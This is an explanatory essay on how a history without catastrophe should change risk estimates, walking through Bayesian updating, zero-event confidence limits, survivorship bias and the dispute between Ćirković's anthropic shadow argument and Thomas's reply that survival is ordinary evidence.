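# Updating on the absence of past catastrophe and the anthropic shadow

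## How a record without catastrophe changes a risk estimate

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that people cannot observe because nobody would be here now if they had happened. The term also refers to the claim that survivors who judge a danger by their own history will underestimate it, since any history they could have would look safe. The claim matters when people argue that a danger must be small because it has not yet caused a catastrophe, as they do about asteroid impacts, very large eruptions, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Ćirković gave the claim a mathematical form in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), and other writers have replied that survivors can use their survival like any other evidence. Following the dispute requires a little probability theory, nearly all of which is also used for hazards that leave many survivors.

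### Rates and clean years

The rate of a hazard, written μ, is the expected number of events per year. Exposure is the amount of time or use during which the event could have happened, measured in years for an earthquake fault and in operations for a surgical complication. If the rate is constant and events occur independently, the chance of no events in t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1% a year, the chance of no events is about 90% over a decade and about 37% over a century.

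Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use this model for the extinction of species, where a constant risk fits the fossil data fairly well. They add that the formula still holds if the rate changes, provided μ is the average rate over the whole period. A record without catastrophe is therefore evidence about the average risk in the past. Using it to estimate future risk requires a separate assumption that the future will resemble that average, which is a bad assumption for some hazards.

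The true rate μ is usually unknown, so people consider a range of candidate rates and weight each by how plausible it seems before they look at the record. These weights are the prior. The likelihood of a candidate rate is the probability of the observed record if that rate were the true one. Multiplying each prior weight by its likelihood, then rescaling so that the weights add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the set of weights after taking the record into account. For a clean record, the likelihood is the survival formula, so t clean years multiply the weight of each candidate rate μ by e^(−μt) before rescaling.

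Suppose someone considers only three possible rates of nuclear war, gives them equal weight, and then sees no nuclear war for 62 years, roughly the time from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 to 2024.

| Candidate rate per year | Prior weight | Chance of 62 clean years | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
| 1% | 33.3% | 53.8% | 35.3% |
| 5% | 33.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |

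The 5% candidate loses almost all its plausibility, because a clean record of that length would be unlikely if the annual risk were that high. The 1% candidate remains about as plausible as before. The average of the candidates, weighted by plausibility, falls from 2.03% a year to 0.56%.

### The same calculation with every rate allowed

The true rate μ could be any positive number, not just one of the three candidates. The gamma distribution is a convenient way to spread belief over all positive values. It is a family of curves with two parameters, a shape a and a rate b. Although b is called a rate, it is a number of years and is different from μ. The height of the curve at μ is proportional to μ^(a−1) × e^(−bμ), and the mean of the distribution is a/b.

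Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of t years without a catastrophe gives μ^(a−1) × e^(−(b+t)μ). This is another gamma curve with the same shape parameter, a, but with b replaced by b + t, so the mean falls from a/b to a/(b+t).

Two people can both put the risk of catastrophe at 1% a year but differ in how certain they are. The first has a gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 100 years, which gives a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The second has a gamma prior with shape 100 and rate 10,000 years, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. After 62 years without a catastrophe, the first person's estimate falls to 1/162, or 0.62%, and the second's falls to 100/10,062, or 0.99%.

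The two settings can be read as imaginary past data. The first person reasons as if they had seen one event in 100 years, so 62 more years without an event add substantially to their evidence. The second reasons as if they had seen 100 events in 10,000 years, so the same 62 years barely change their estimate. A thousand years without an event would lower the first estimate to 0.09%, but the second only to 0.91%.

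### Known chances and unknown constants

If the second person is certain that the risk is exactly 1%, the curve is a spike at that value and there is only one candidate. Multiplying its weight by e^(−μt) and rescaling gives the same weight as before, so survival doesn't change the estimate. Similarly, if someone throws a fair hundred-sided die once a year and one face means catastrophe, the next throw after 62 safe ones is exactly as dangerous as the first.

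Caves meets the same behaviour in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique of a rule by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott for forecasting how long a thing will last from its age alone. If one models the journal *Nature* with a constant death rate of one in 60 years, the forecasts look too gloomy, because such a rate makes no allowance for a long publication record as evidence of continued success. Gott's rule goes to the opposite extreme and amounts to a death rate of one divided by the present age. A gamma prior of shape 1 reproduces that figure if b shrinks to zero, that is, if the forecaster brings no outside knowledge whatever. Caves objects that real cases come with time scales of their own, and that these belong in the prior. (A person of ninety has a long clean record and a poor outlook.)

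For most catastrophic risks, our knowledge of the rate falls between certainty and complete ignorance. The rate may well be constant, but nobody knows its value. Survival then lowers the estimate even if the rate has stayed the same. The first person's estimate drops from 1% to 0.62% because they have learned more about the rate, so the drop doesn't show that the world has become safer since 1962.

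Demographers know that a group's death rate can fall even when no member's does. If members have different but constant death rates, the frail tend to die first, leaving a more robust group. Several analysts had fitted curves to AI agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths and concluded that an agent's risk of failure per minute declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such data cannot distinguish a risk that falls within each task from a mixture of tasks that differ in difficulty. We have only one planet rather than a population, but a similar effect applies to the rates of catastrophe we consider possible. Each year without a catastrophe makes the high rates less probable relative to the low ones, so our estimate of the risk falls even if the actual risk is constant.

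### Two dinners with revolvers

Dynomight's blog post *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (2024) uses a pair of stories to isolate this difference. It starts with someone in 1962 who estimates a 25% chance that the Cuban missile crisis could have become a nuclear war and a 4% chance of an equally grave crisis in any year, which makes the risk of war 1% a year. Then 62 years pass without war. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one war in that time would be nearly half. One school of thought says the estimate should now come down. A second says that nobody would be making the calculation if there had been a war, and that data which could only ever lower the estimate are suspect and should be ignored or at least given much less weight.

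In the first story, a host kidnaps a guest and brings out a box of identical-looking revolvers. Half are empty and half have bullets in all six chambers. The guest picks one at random, holds it to their own head and pulls the trigger. If the guest survives, the host offers a bet that costs $60 and pays $100 if the revolver is empty. The guest should accept, because a loaded revolver would have fired, so this one is empty and the $40 profit is certain.

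The second dinner is the same except that every revolver has three bullets and three empty chambers, and the bet pays if a chamber chosen at random is empty. Because all the revolvers were alike to begin with, the guest has learned nothing about this one by surviving. The guest is equally likely to win $40 or lose $60, and should refuse the bet because the average result is a loss of $10.

Both guests faced a one-in-two chance of death, and only a living guest could be offered the bet. If the threat of death spoiled the evidence, it would do so equally for both. But the first survivor learns everything about the revolver because the revolvers at that dinner differed from one another, while the second learns nothing because the revolvers were all alike. Dynomight adds that the reasoning would be the same if the guest fired into the ground and went home if the gun went off, or drew marbles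 from a bag.

For nuclear war, the size of the revision depends on how wide the prior is. With a broad prior around 1%, Dynomight's estimate falls to 0.637% after 62 years, while with a narrow one it falls only to 0.986%. (The gamma example gives nearly the same numbers because it starts from the same mean and a similar contrast in width.) Dynomight prefers the broad prior, arguing that the politics that might lead to a war are far too complicated for anyone to be sure the risk is close to 1%. That seems right, since the 1% is itself the product of two guesses, 25% and 4%. Even with the broad prior, the revision is modest, and it would take something like another thousand years of peace to prove much.

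The same reasoning applies to Dynomight's example of a chainsaw juggler who points to a few months without an accident. A friend replies, "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here." The friend is right to worry, but the better reason is that chainsaws were already known to be dangerous, and a few months are too short a trial to outweigh that knowledge.

### Why zero events do not mean zero risk

The simplest estimate of a rate is the number of events divided by the number of periods observed. It works well when there have been many events. When there have been none, the estimate is zero however short the record, which would imply that the hazard is impossible even after a single afternoon of observation.

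*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in estimating the risk of power sources suddenly disconnecting from an electricity grid. Some sources had no recorded trips during a four-year window, so dividing events by years removed them from the risk calculation whatever their size, which the paper calls physically unreasonable. The paper instead uses the gamma prior, with settings chosen for each type of technology. The estimate after n events in T years is (a+n)/(b+T), which extends the earlier formula to cases where events have occurred. The data almost entirely determine the estimate for a cable with 53 recorded trips, while the estimate for wind farms with none depends mostly on the prior and stays above zero.

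If catastrophes occur at a constant annual rate μ, the probability of t years without one is e^(−μt). This is greater than zero for any finite t, so a clean record can make a candidate rate very implausible but can never exclude it. A clean record is only weak evidence against low rates. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of 62 years without catastrophe is 94%, so a record of that length is almost useless for distinguishing such a hazard from none.

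A clean record can set an upper limit on a risk. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use a formula they credit to Hanley. After n patients without a given complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. If each trial carries a chance p of the complication, the probability that n trials in a row are clean is (1−p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any larger, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty.

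If each of the 62 years without nuclear war counts as one trial, the rule gives an upper limit of about 4.8% a year. That is well above the estimate's starting point of 1%, so the absence of nuclear war since 1962 falls well short of proving that the risk is negligible. The rule also applies to patients, parachutes or machines.

A Bayesian analysis can give the same upper limit. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* works through the case of zero counts with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. The resulting probability density is highest at a rate of zero and falls exponentially as the rate increases, with 95% of the probability below three expected events over the period of observation. For 62 years, that is again 4.8% a year. A more informative prior changes this limit. The first person in the gamma example, whose prior is equivalent to a century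 of imaginary data, gets a 95% limit of 3/162, or about 1.9% a year.

The 3/n ceiling is easy to misuse as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that it is deliberately pessimistic and that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. If none of ten separate hazards has occurred in n trials, adding up their ceilings gives 30/n. But the event "at least one of the ten" has not occurred either, so the ceiling on their combined chance is 3/n. The rule can also mislead when applied to drug side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance calls for the 3/n rule when a side effect never appeared in trials and was discovered only after the drug went on sale, and the rule can then suggest a higher frequency than the real one. For example, if a side effect affects one patient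 in 100,000 and never appears in a trial of 3,000, it would be recorded as possibly affecting one in 1,000.

The record itself needs checking before any of this arithmetic. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask about exposure (how many patients the researchers studied and for how long) and about how thorough the methods for detecting adverse effects were. A clean record is weak evidence of low risk if the events would have escaped notice, and for some catastrophes no detection method could have been thorough enough.

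### When the outcome decides who can look

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War, when analysts deciding where to add armour to bombers could inspect only the aircraft that had returned. Vintage Aviation News' *Making Aircraft Survivable* describes the fuselages and wings of these planes as full of holes. The extra armour was mostly needed elsewhere, rather than on the fuselages and wings as the holes naively suggested. A plane could evidently take heavy damage in those areas and still fly home, while planes hit in more vital places had not returned to be inspected.

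In an invented example, enemy fire hits 100 bombers in the engine and 100 in the fuselage. Sixty of the bombers hit in the engine crash, but only 5 of those hit in the fuselage do. An inspector at the airfield finds 40 planes with engine damage and 95 with fuselage damage, and might conclude that enemy gunners hit fuselages more than twice as often as engines, even though they hit both equally often.

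The story is usually told about the statistician Abraham Wald, who did work on the problem. His wartime memoranda survive in a 1980 reprint, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. The story's dramatic details are less well supported, though the statistical point does not depend on them. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds only two sources for this part of his work, the memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a colleague's memoir, and regards everything else as fiction.

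An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises because some outcomes would have left nobody able to observe them. The aircraft example is similar, but the analysts were safe on the ground and only the crews of the lost planes could not report. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) gives another similar example, which goes back to the philosopher John Leslie. Someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net will never catch a fish two centimetres long, so they should not infer from the catch that the lake has none. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe a case in which the observers' own existence depends on the outcome. If humans could evolve only after 10 million years without asteroid impacts, any human who examines the past will find 10 million such years, whatever the true rate of impacts.

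The analysts of the bombers had a great advantage because they could know how many planes had taken off. People estimating the risk of an observer-ending event, a catastrophe that leaves nobody to look back on it, have no equivalent count and can study only one planet, which has survived.

The gamma example shows the second school's concern. Before the 62 years begin, the first person's estimate is 1% and the chance of a clean record is 100/162, or about 62%. If the record is clean, the estimate falls to 0.62%. If there is at least one event, an onlooker with the same prior would raise it to about 1.62%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 1%, as it must be for anyone who updates correctly. But if the event is observer-ending, nobody on the planet is left to raise the estimate, so everyone who survives to revise it lowers it, including survivors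 in a world where the true rate is 5%.

Dynomight does not think this should trouble the survivors, and offers another game to show why. One bag contains nine blue marbles and one red, and another contains one blue and nine red. A player picks a bag at random, looks at one marble and puts it back, and may then pay $50 to receive $10 for each blue marble in the bag. If the marble is blue, the bag is nine times as likely to be the mostly blue one as the mostly red one, so the average payout is $82 and the player should buy. The player should still buy if the rules change so that anyone who sees a red marble goes home, or dies, without an offer. The average payout after seeing a blue marble is still $82, regardless of what would have happened after a red one.

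But the player knows the contents of both bags and that the game began with a fair choice between them. Nobody has comparable information about how planets' rates of catastrophe are determined, or about how many other observers exist or might have existed. So even after someone has stated a prior and counted the years without catastrophe, the question remains whether it matters that a catastrophe would have removed the person making the estimate.

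## The argument that survivors underestimate catastrophic risk

Ćirković thinks this selection effect matters a great deal. He came to the question through astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis argue that complex life is scarce partly because it needs enough catastrophe to clear away old species and make room for new ones, but not so much that it is wiped out. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* responds with the example of the asteroid, between 10 and 20 kilometres across, that hit Earth about 65 million years ago and set off a mass extinction. If it had been much smaller or larger, there would be no humans today. Humans who study the impact will therefore find that it was roughly the right size, and they cannot tell from this whether such luck is common or rare among planets.

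Ćirković then applies the same reasoning to disasters that would have left nobody to study the geological record. Survivors can never find such a disaster in their past, even though one could still happen.

### One eruption

In Ćirković's model, a single event may or may not have happened during a fixed period in the past. His example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, which according to one speculative hypothesis cut the human population to about 1,000 some 74,000 years ago. Such an eruption is a potentially lethal event, meaning one that might leave no observers. P is the chance that it happens during the period, and Q is the chance that observers survive it if it does, so its lethality is 1 − Q.

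The period can end in three ways:

- There is no eruption, with probability 1 − P.
- There is an eruption and people survive it, with probability PQ.
- There is an eruption and nobody survives it, with probability P(1 − Q).

People are alive at the end in the first two cases, which have a total probability of 1 − P + PQ. Given that they are alive, the probability that the eruption happened is therefore

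PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is Bayes' rule with our own existence as the evidence. The result never exceeds P, because the denominator minus Q equals (1 − P)(1 − Q), which is never negative.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) adopts this model and its main example, in which P is 0.5 over a million years and Q is 0.1. Of 2,000 planets with those settings, about 1,000 have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 1,000 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on only 100 of them. That leaves 1,100 inhabited planets, of which 100, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, 5.5 times as high.

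The paper calls this ratio the overconfidence parameter, η. Dividing P by the survivors' figure gives

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which is the same as P + (1 − P)/Q. When the event is rare, P is close to zero and η is close to 1/Q. A rare event that observers survive one time in ten will turn up in survivors' records about a tenth as often as it really happens.

| Chance of surviving the event, Q | η when P = 0.5 | η when P = 0.01 |
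|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 5.50 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99.0 |
| 0.001 | 500.5 | 990.0 |

As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. When Q is exactly zero, survivors never find the event in their past, whether its probability was 1% or 99%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to end humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". Tegmark and Bostrom had already warned in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) that the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that such events are rare.

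The vocabulary of these papers can mislead. They call P the "a priori" probability and the survivors' figure the "a posteriori" one, but P in this model is a fact about volcanoes, and has nothing to do with anyone's opinion before seeing the evidence. To work out the figure of one in eleven, a person must already know that P is one in two, and somebody who knew that would not be overconfident. The warning is for people who don't know P and try to read it off the record. (Ćirković's chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) adds a smaller trap by describing Q in words as the probability of extinction, though its formulas work only if Q is the probability of survival.)

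### Many periods

Nobody can estimate a rate from one eruption, so Ćirković and colleagues also sketch a model with N periods, each of which may contain a potentially lethal event. They use the letter α for P and β for the lethality, 1 − Q. In the notation used so far, the probability that a planet has exactly k events and its observers survive them all is

C(N,k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(N−k) × Q^k.

Here C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N periods contain the events. Without its last factor, the formula is the ordinary probability of k heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The last factor, Q^k, is the chance of surviving k events in a row. Keeping P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, four periods give these results (the second column includes eruptions on planets that have already lost their inhabitants):

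| Eruptions in four periods | Share of all planets | Planets with this many eruptions and survivors | Share of surviving planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 25% | 2.5% | 27.3% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 0.375% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.025% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.0006% | under 0.01% |

The average planet has two eruptions, while the average surviving planet has about 0.36. More than two thirds of the surviving planets have had no eruption at all. The ratio of the two averages is again 5.5, and it is the same for any number of periods. The total chance of survival is (1 − P + PQ)^N, and dividing by it leaves each period on a surviving planet with the same one-in-eleven chance of an eruption as before. A longer record therefore brings the survivors' observed frequency closer to one in eleven rather than to the true chance.

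The paper also considers what survivors could infer if they knew neither P nor the lethality and began by giving every combination equal weight. If they find no events, they learn nothing about lethality, because nothing has put it to the test. If they find several, very high lethality becomes implausible, since they would probably not have come through so many. (The printed formula for this result divides by (1 + k)(1 + N) where it should multiply.)

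Ćirković and colleagues propose, as a next step, simulating a large number of worlds for each pair of settings, and they expect survivors to be a strongly biased sample. A blog post, *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy*, describes a similar simulation. It has 100,000 worlds that begin with ten people each. There are fifty types of disaster, which kill 2% of the population, 4%, and so on up to 100%, and each type has a 1% chance of striking in any year. The post then estimates the disaster rates an average observer would infer from perfect knowledge of their own world's history. The average is taken over people rather than worlds, so populous worlds count for more.

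Observers undercount survivable disasters only slightly, because a world that loses most of its people usually grows back and has about as many observers over its whole history as it would have had anyway. When the author assumes that severe disasters do lasting damage to a world's growth rate and the population it can support, the average observer puts the worst survivable disasters at about half their true rate. The author warns that this result is sensitive to the model's settings and does not offer it as a measurement of the real effect, but suspects that the real effect is larger.

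### Severity and time

Real hazards vary in severity, and a catastrophe that would have prevented our existence if it were recent might have made no difference if it were ancient. Ćirković and colleagues draw a diagram of severity against time since the Earth's formation, with a line that slopes down towards the present. Only events below the line are compatible with people being here now. They call the region above the line the anthropic shadow.

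The line slopes because life needs time to recover. Early in the Earth's history, collisions with bodies hundreds of kilometres across may have melted the whole crust several times, but humans evolved some four billion years later. Recovery from a mass extinction seems to take tens of millions of years. A footnote in the paper gives the hypothetical example of dinosaurs that had evolved intelligence before the impact 65 million years ago. The impact would have killed them and probably left the planet unfit for new observers two million years later, but it did not prevent observers from evolving by one million years ago.

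The shadow covers much smaller events at the recent end of the diagram. Ćirković (2008), in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, points out that geologists will never find traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, however hard they search. Such an asteroid could still strike in the next million years.

This matters to scientists who estimate how often large events happen by fitting a curve to the sizes and dates of known ones. If they extend the curve to events large enough to have ended our line of descent, their estimates will be too low, because no surviving record could include such events. Scientists already correct for erosion, which removes old traces whether or not observers exist. Ćirković and colleagues want a second correction, for the missing observers, and complain that standard risk analysis usually omits it. They don't supply one that a geologist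 could apply, and they say that accurate corrections will need more realistic models. The line in their diagram is only a sketch, although they see a possible illustration of it in the ages and sizes of the Earth's craters.

Selection can also make survivors overestimate some risks. Ćirković remarks in a footnote to the 2007 paper that mass extinctions may help intelligent life to evolve by opening up room for new species. If so, observers will find enough mass extinctions in their own past for intelligence to have evolved, even if such extinctions are much rarer on a typical planet. The Earth's record could then overstate how often moderate catastrophes happen and understate how often the worst ones do.

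### Which hazards the argument covers

Ćirković and colleagues set three conditions for a hazard to be subject to the anthropic shadow. It must be able to destroy our species or its ancestors, it must be sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of its frequency must rest largely on the Earth's own record. A hazard that cannot remove observers does not bias the record they see. If people understood a hazard well enough to predict when it would strike, they would not need to count past cases.

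The third condition excludes more cases than one might expect. One is the chance that a passing black hole will destroy the Earth tomorrow. The Earth's complete history would not be enough to estimate this chance, but astronomers can estimate it because they know roughly what kinds of objects there are in the Sun's neighbourhood. They did not learn this from the fact that the Earth is still here, so their estimate needs hardly any correction.

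The paper lists four kinds of hazard that satisfy the conditions to some degree: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby stellar explosions, and extremely strong solar flares. Stellar explosions fit less well than eruptions because astronomers can count them in other galaxies. The paper describes supereruptions as perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe that originates on Earth.

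All four are natural hazards. Ćirković and colleagues consider man-made disasters more probable, including nuclear war, biological accidents and artificial intelligence, but they say it is generally difficult to learn anything about these from the statistics of deep history. They make an exception for particle-collider accidents, because nature might produce the same catastrophe without human help. In his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Ćirković is blunter and sees no clear way to treat major man-made hazards statistically. People who invoke the anthropic shadow for nuclear war or AI are therefore extending the argument well beyond its original cases, from geological records to a few decades of history.

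### From the survivors' average to an estimate

Part of the argument's appeal is that anyone can check the arithmetic without a theory of what it means to be an observer. If you simulate many worlds with a fixed P and discard those with no survivors, the average number of events in the remaining worlds will be lower than P implies. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, rejects the argument as a whole but accepts this step as certainly true.

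Inferring low risk from a clean record also resembles mistakes that most people recognise. Thomas (2024), another critic, describes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack in a hundred years. This tells him little or nothing about the diet, since he would have found the same thing among centenarians on any other diet. Survivors who take comfort in their planet's clean record seem to be in the same position, as does the person with the wide-meshed net.

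The factor of 5.5 is correct for predicting the record from a known P. Suppose volcanologists worked out from physics alone that P is 0.5 and that nine eruptions in ten would be fatal to observers. They should then expect geologists to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven, and should not take such a sparse record as a sign that their physics is wrong.

Risk analysts usually have to reason in the opposite direction, from a record of perhaps one eruption in eleven periods to the value of P. The simulation doesn't justify multiplying their figure by 5.5, because every world in it has the same P. They need to compare worlds with different values of P, which produce survivors at different rates. If Q is 0.1 and P is 0.5, only about one planet in 700 still has observers after eleven periods. If P is instead one in eleven, about 39% do. Thomas argues that this difference cancels out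 the undercount, so a long historical record is a reliable guide to P.

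## The reply that survival is ordinary evidence

Thomas starts from a rule shared by most theories of evidence: what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it makes no difference in itself that they could hardly have had any other. People know that life on Earth has lasted billions of years. That record is more likely if catastrophes that would end all life are rare, so it should make people think they are rare, even though nobody could have observed that one had happened.

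Thomas, a philosopher, published the argument in September 2024 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. The closest thing to a published response is a long discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the reader who raised the most direct objection later withdrew it.

### Jack and the supervolcano

Thomas adapts the eruption model to a planet with one inhabitant in each generation, so that P is the chance of an eruption before each generation. Jack belongs to the nth generation, where n is large. He knows Q and wants to estimate P. He learns from the geological record that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far, and that none of these eruptions was fatal.

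Thomas thinks that Jack should become confident that P is close to f, just as someone who flips a coin many times becomes confident that the chance of heads is close to the share of heads so far. He breaks the argument into three claims:

- Long survival is evidence that P is low.
- Given that life has survived, the observed frequency f is evidence for a value of P higher than f.
- These two effects cancel, so the whole record points to a value of P close to f.

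He thinks Ćirković and colleagues concentrated on the second claim and overlooked the first, although he admits he finds their exact position hard to work out.

Counting planets shows how the cancellation works. Suppose Q is 0.1 and the record shows one eruption in eleven periods. Suppose also that P is either 1/11 or 1/2, and that Jack finds the two equally plausible before he sees any evidence. Imagine a million planets for each value of P.

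| | P = 1/11 | P = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Planets with survivors after eleven periods | 391,035 | 1,393 |
| Planets with exactly one eruption, with or without survivors | 385,543 | 5,371 |
| Planets with exactly one eruption and survivors | 38,554 | 537 |

Suppose Jack first considers the fact that his planet still has people on it. Planets with survivors are 281 times as common when P is 1/11 as when P is 1/2, so this strongly favours the lower value. He then learns that there has been exactly one eruption. When P is 1/2, that is true of 537 of the 1,393 surviving planets, or 39%. When P is 1/11, it is true of 38,554 of 391,035, or only 10%, because most of those planets have had no eruption at all. The eruption therefore favours the higher value of P by about 3.9 to 1. Dividing Jack's earlier odds of 281 to 1 by 3.9 leaves odds of 72 to 1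 in favour of 1/11.

Jack could also take the same facts in the opposite order. Planets with exactly one eruption are 72 times as common when P is 1/11 as when P is 1/2, whether or not anyone survived. He then learns that the one eruption was not fatal. The chance of that is one in ten on either kind of planet, so learning this rules out nine tenths of the planets of each kind and leaves the odds at 72 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in either order.

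The same holds for a record of any length. If there have been fn eruptions in n generations, the chance that none was fatal is Q^(fn). P affects how many eruptions there are, but once Jack knows that number, the chance that anyone survived them does not depend on P.

### What the factor of 5.5 measures

The factor of 5.5 from the 2010 paper has a correct meaning within this analysis. For survivors, the value of P that would make the frequency f most likely is

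f / (Q + (1 − Q)f).

If f is 1/11 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 1/2, which is 5.5 times f. So if someone already knows that there were no fatal eruptions, then learning that the frequency was 1/11 gives them evidence that points towards 1/2. It is a mistake to stop there, because they already had much stronger evidence for a low value.

Thomas calls this base-rate neglect: judging a hypothesis by one piece of evidence while ignoring how probable it was beforehand. He illustrates it with a medical test. Suppose only 1% of people with a disease test negative, so a negative result is good evidence of health. If 9,990 out of 10,000 people tested have the disease, about 100 of them will test negative, along with the ten healthy people. Someone with a negative result is still about 91% likely to be ill.

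As the record gets longer, the evidence from survival grows much faster than the evidence from frequency, so more data would not rescue the correction. If Jack found ten eruptions in 110 periods, the frequency alone would favour a P of 1/2 over 1/11 by more than 800,000 to 1, but survival would favour 1/11 by about 3 × 10^24 to 1.

The two sides differ most sharply when Q is zero and every eruption is fatal. Jack can then infer from his own existence that there have been no eruptions, so the geological record adds nothing. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that such a record deserves no confidence, while Thomas concludes that Jack should be confident that P is close to zero. With the same two candidate values, 350,494 of the million planets with a P of 1/11 would last eleven periods, compared with 488 of the million with a P of 1/2. An estimate of zero is almost certainly too low, since P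 cannot be less than zero. But the same is true of estimating a zero chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails a thousand times in a row, and those flips are still evidence about the coin.

### The 2010 formula gives the same answer

The model for many periods in Ćirković and colleagues supports Thomas's conclusion, though the paper does not draw it. Its formula for k survived events in N periods is proportional to

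[P^k × (1 − P)^(N−k)] × [Q^k].

The first bracket contains only P, and the second contains only Q. The paper starts from a uniform prior, so the posterior is proportional to this product. Anyone estimating P can therefore ignore the second bracket and use the first, which is the coin-tossing part of the formula.

With equal initial weights, the first bracket gives P a posterior of Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1), which is a beta distribution. The distribution Beta(a, b) describes a quantity between 0 and 1. Its height at P is proportional to P^(a−1) × (1 − P)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). The posterior therefore peaks at k/N, the frequency that the survivors observe, and has a mean of (k + 1)/(N + 2).

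For one eruption in eleven periods, the posterior for P peaks at 1/11 and has a mean of 2/13, or about 15%. The mean is higher than the peak because the prior treats very high values of P as just as plausible as low ones. This difference is not a correction for missing observers, and it would be the same for someone estimating a coin's bias from one head in eleven tosses. The paper plots the case of two events in four periods, where the posterior is symmetrical around 1/2, the frequency in the record.

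The paper also plots the probability that observers exist for each combination of P and lethality. That probability is highest where both are low, which amounts to Thomas's first claim. Ćirković and colleagues discuss what the survivors' record implies about lethality, but not what it implies about P once survival counts as evidence.

The separation does depend on the prior. Suppose somebody believes that planets with frequent eruptions also tend to have deadlier ones. If their planet survives several eruptions, they should lower their estimate of lethality, and therefore also lower their estimate of P a little. This moves their estimate of P further from the value that follows from the shadow argument. The revision doesn't depend on being a survivor, since a distant astronomer with the same beliefs would make it too.

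The shadow returns only if one treats survival as certain from the outset. In the formula, this means dividing by (1 − P + PQ)^N, the total probability of surviving N periods. Dividing removes all the evidence survival provides about P and leaves only the evidence from the frequency. The dispute is about whether there is any good reason to do this.

### A coin, a dog and a Martian

Thomas looks for such a reason by changing an ordinary coin-flipping case into Jack's case one feature at a time. In the ordinary case, Jacob is at home and flips a coin n times to find out how biased it is. If a fraction f of the flips land heads and n is large, he should think the chance of heads is close to f.

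Suppose Jacob also has a dog, Gemma, who barks with probability 1 − Q each time she sees heads. Gemma stays silent throughout. Silence is more likely when there are few heads, so if the experiment were run many times, the silent runs would contain a smaller share of heads on average than the coin's bias implies. Jacob can still ignore Gemma's silence when he estimates the bias, because he has counted the heads himself, and given that count, the probability of silence is Q^(fn) whatever the bias.

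Toby Crisford had already made this argument in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which was online by August 2022. In his example, catastrophes never kill everyone, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. Crisford shows that inhabitants who still see a blue sky can ignore its color and estimate the catastrophe rate from their historical record, because two considerations cancel exactly. These inhabitants will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, which is a reason to raise their estimate, but a blue sky is also more likely when the rate is low, which is a reason to lower it. When Thomas's paper appeared, Crisford wrote in the discussion that it made precisely his claim in much more detail.

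The examples of the sky and the dog show that a biased sample of histories is not enough to justify a correction. If the shadow is real, it must come from something special about observers. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) doubts that observers are special and argues that the same pattern of inference applies to any set of things that have passed through an uncertain selection.

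Thomas's next character is Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She belongs to the same generation as Jack and learns the whole history of the Earth. Jill would have existed even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, and she could have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past. She finds none, and finds that eruptions occurred with frequency f. Like Jacob, she should conclude that P is close to f. (The step from Jacob to Jill is open to more doubt than the others, because eruptions affect how many people ever live while barking does not, and Thomas needs a premise about chances that some theories of observers reject.)

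Jack and Jill can share nearly all their evidence, including how eruptions work, the value of Q, the frequency f, and the fact that there is a Jack on Earth and a Jill on Mars. The main exception is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Thomas questions whether this could bear on volcanoes. Given their shared evidence, each could only be Jack or Jill, whether P is high or low. Jack is therefore equally likely to learn that he is Jack whatever the value of P, so he should agree with Jill.

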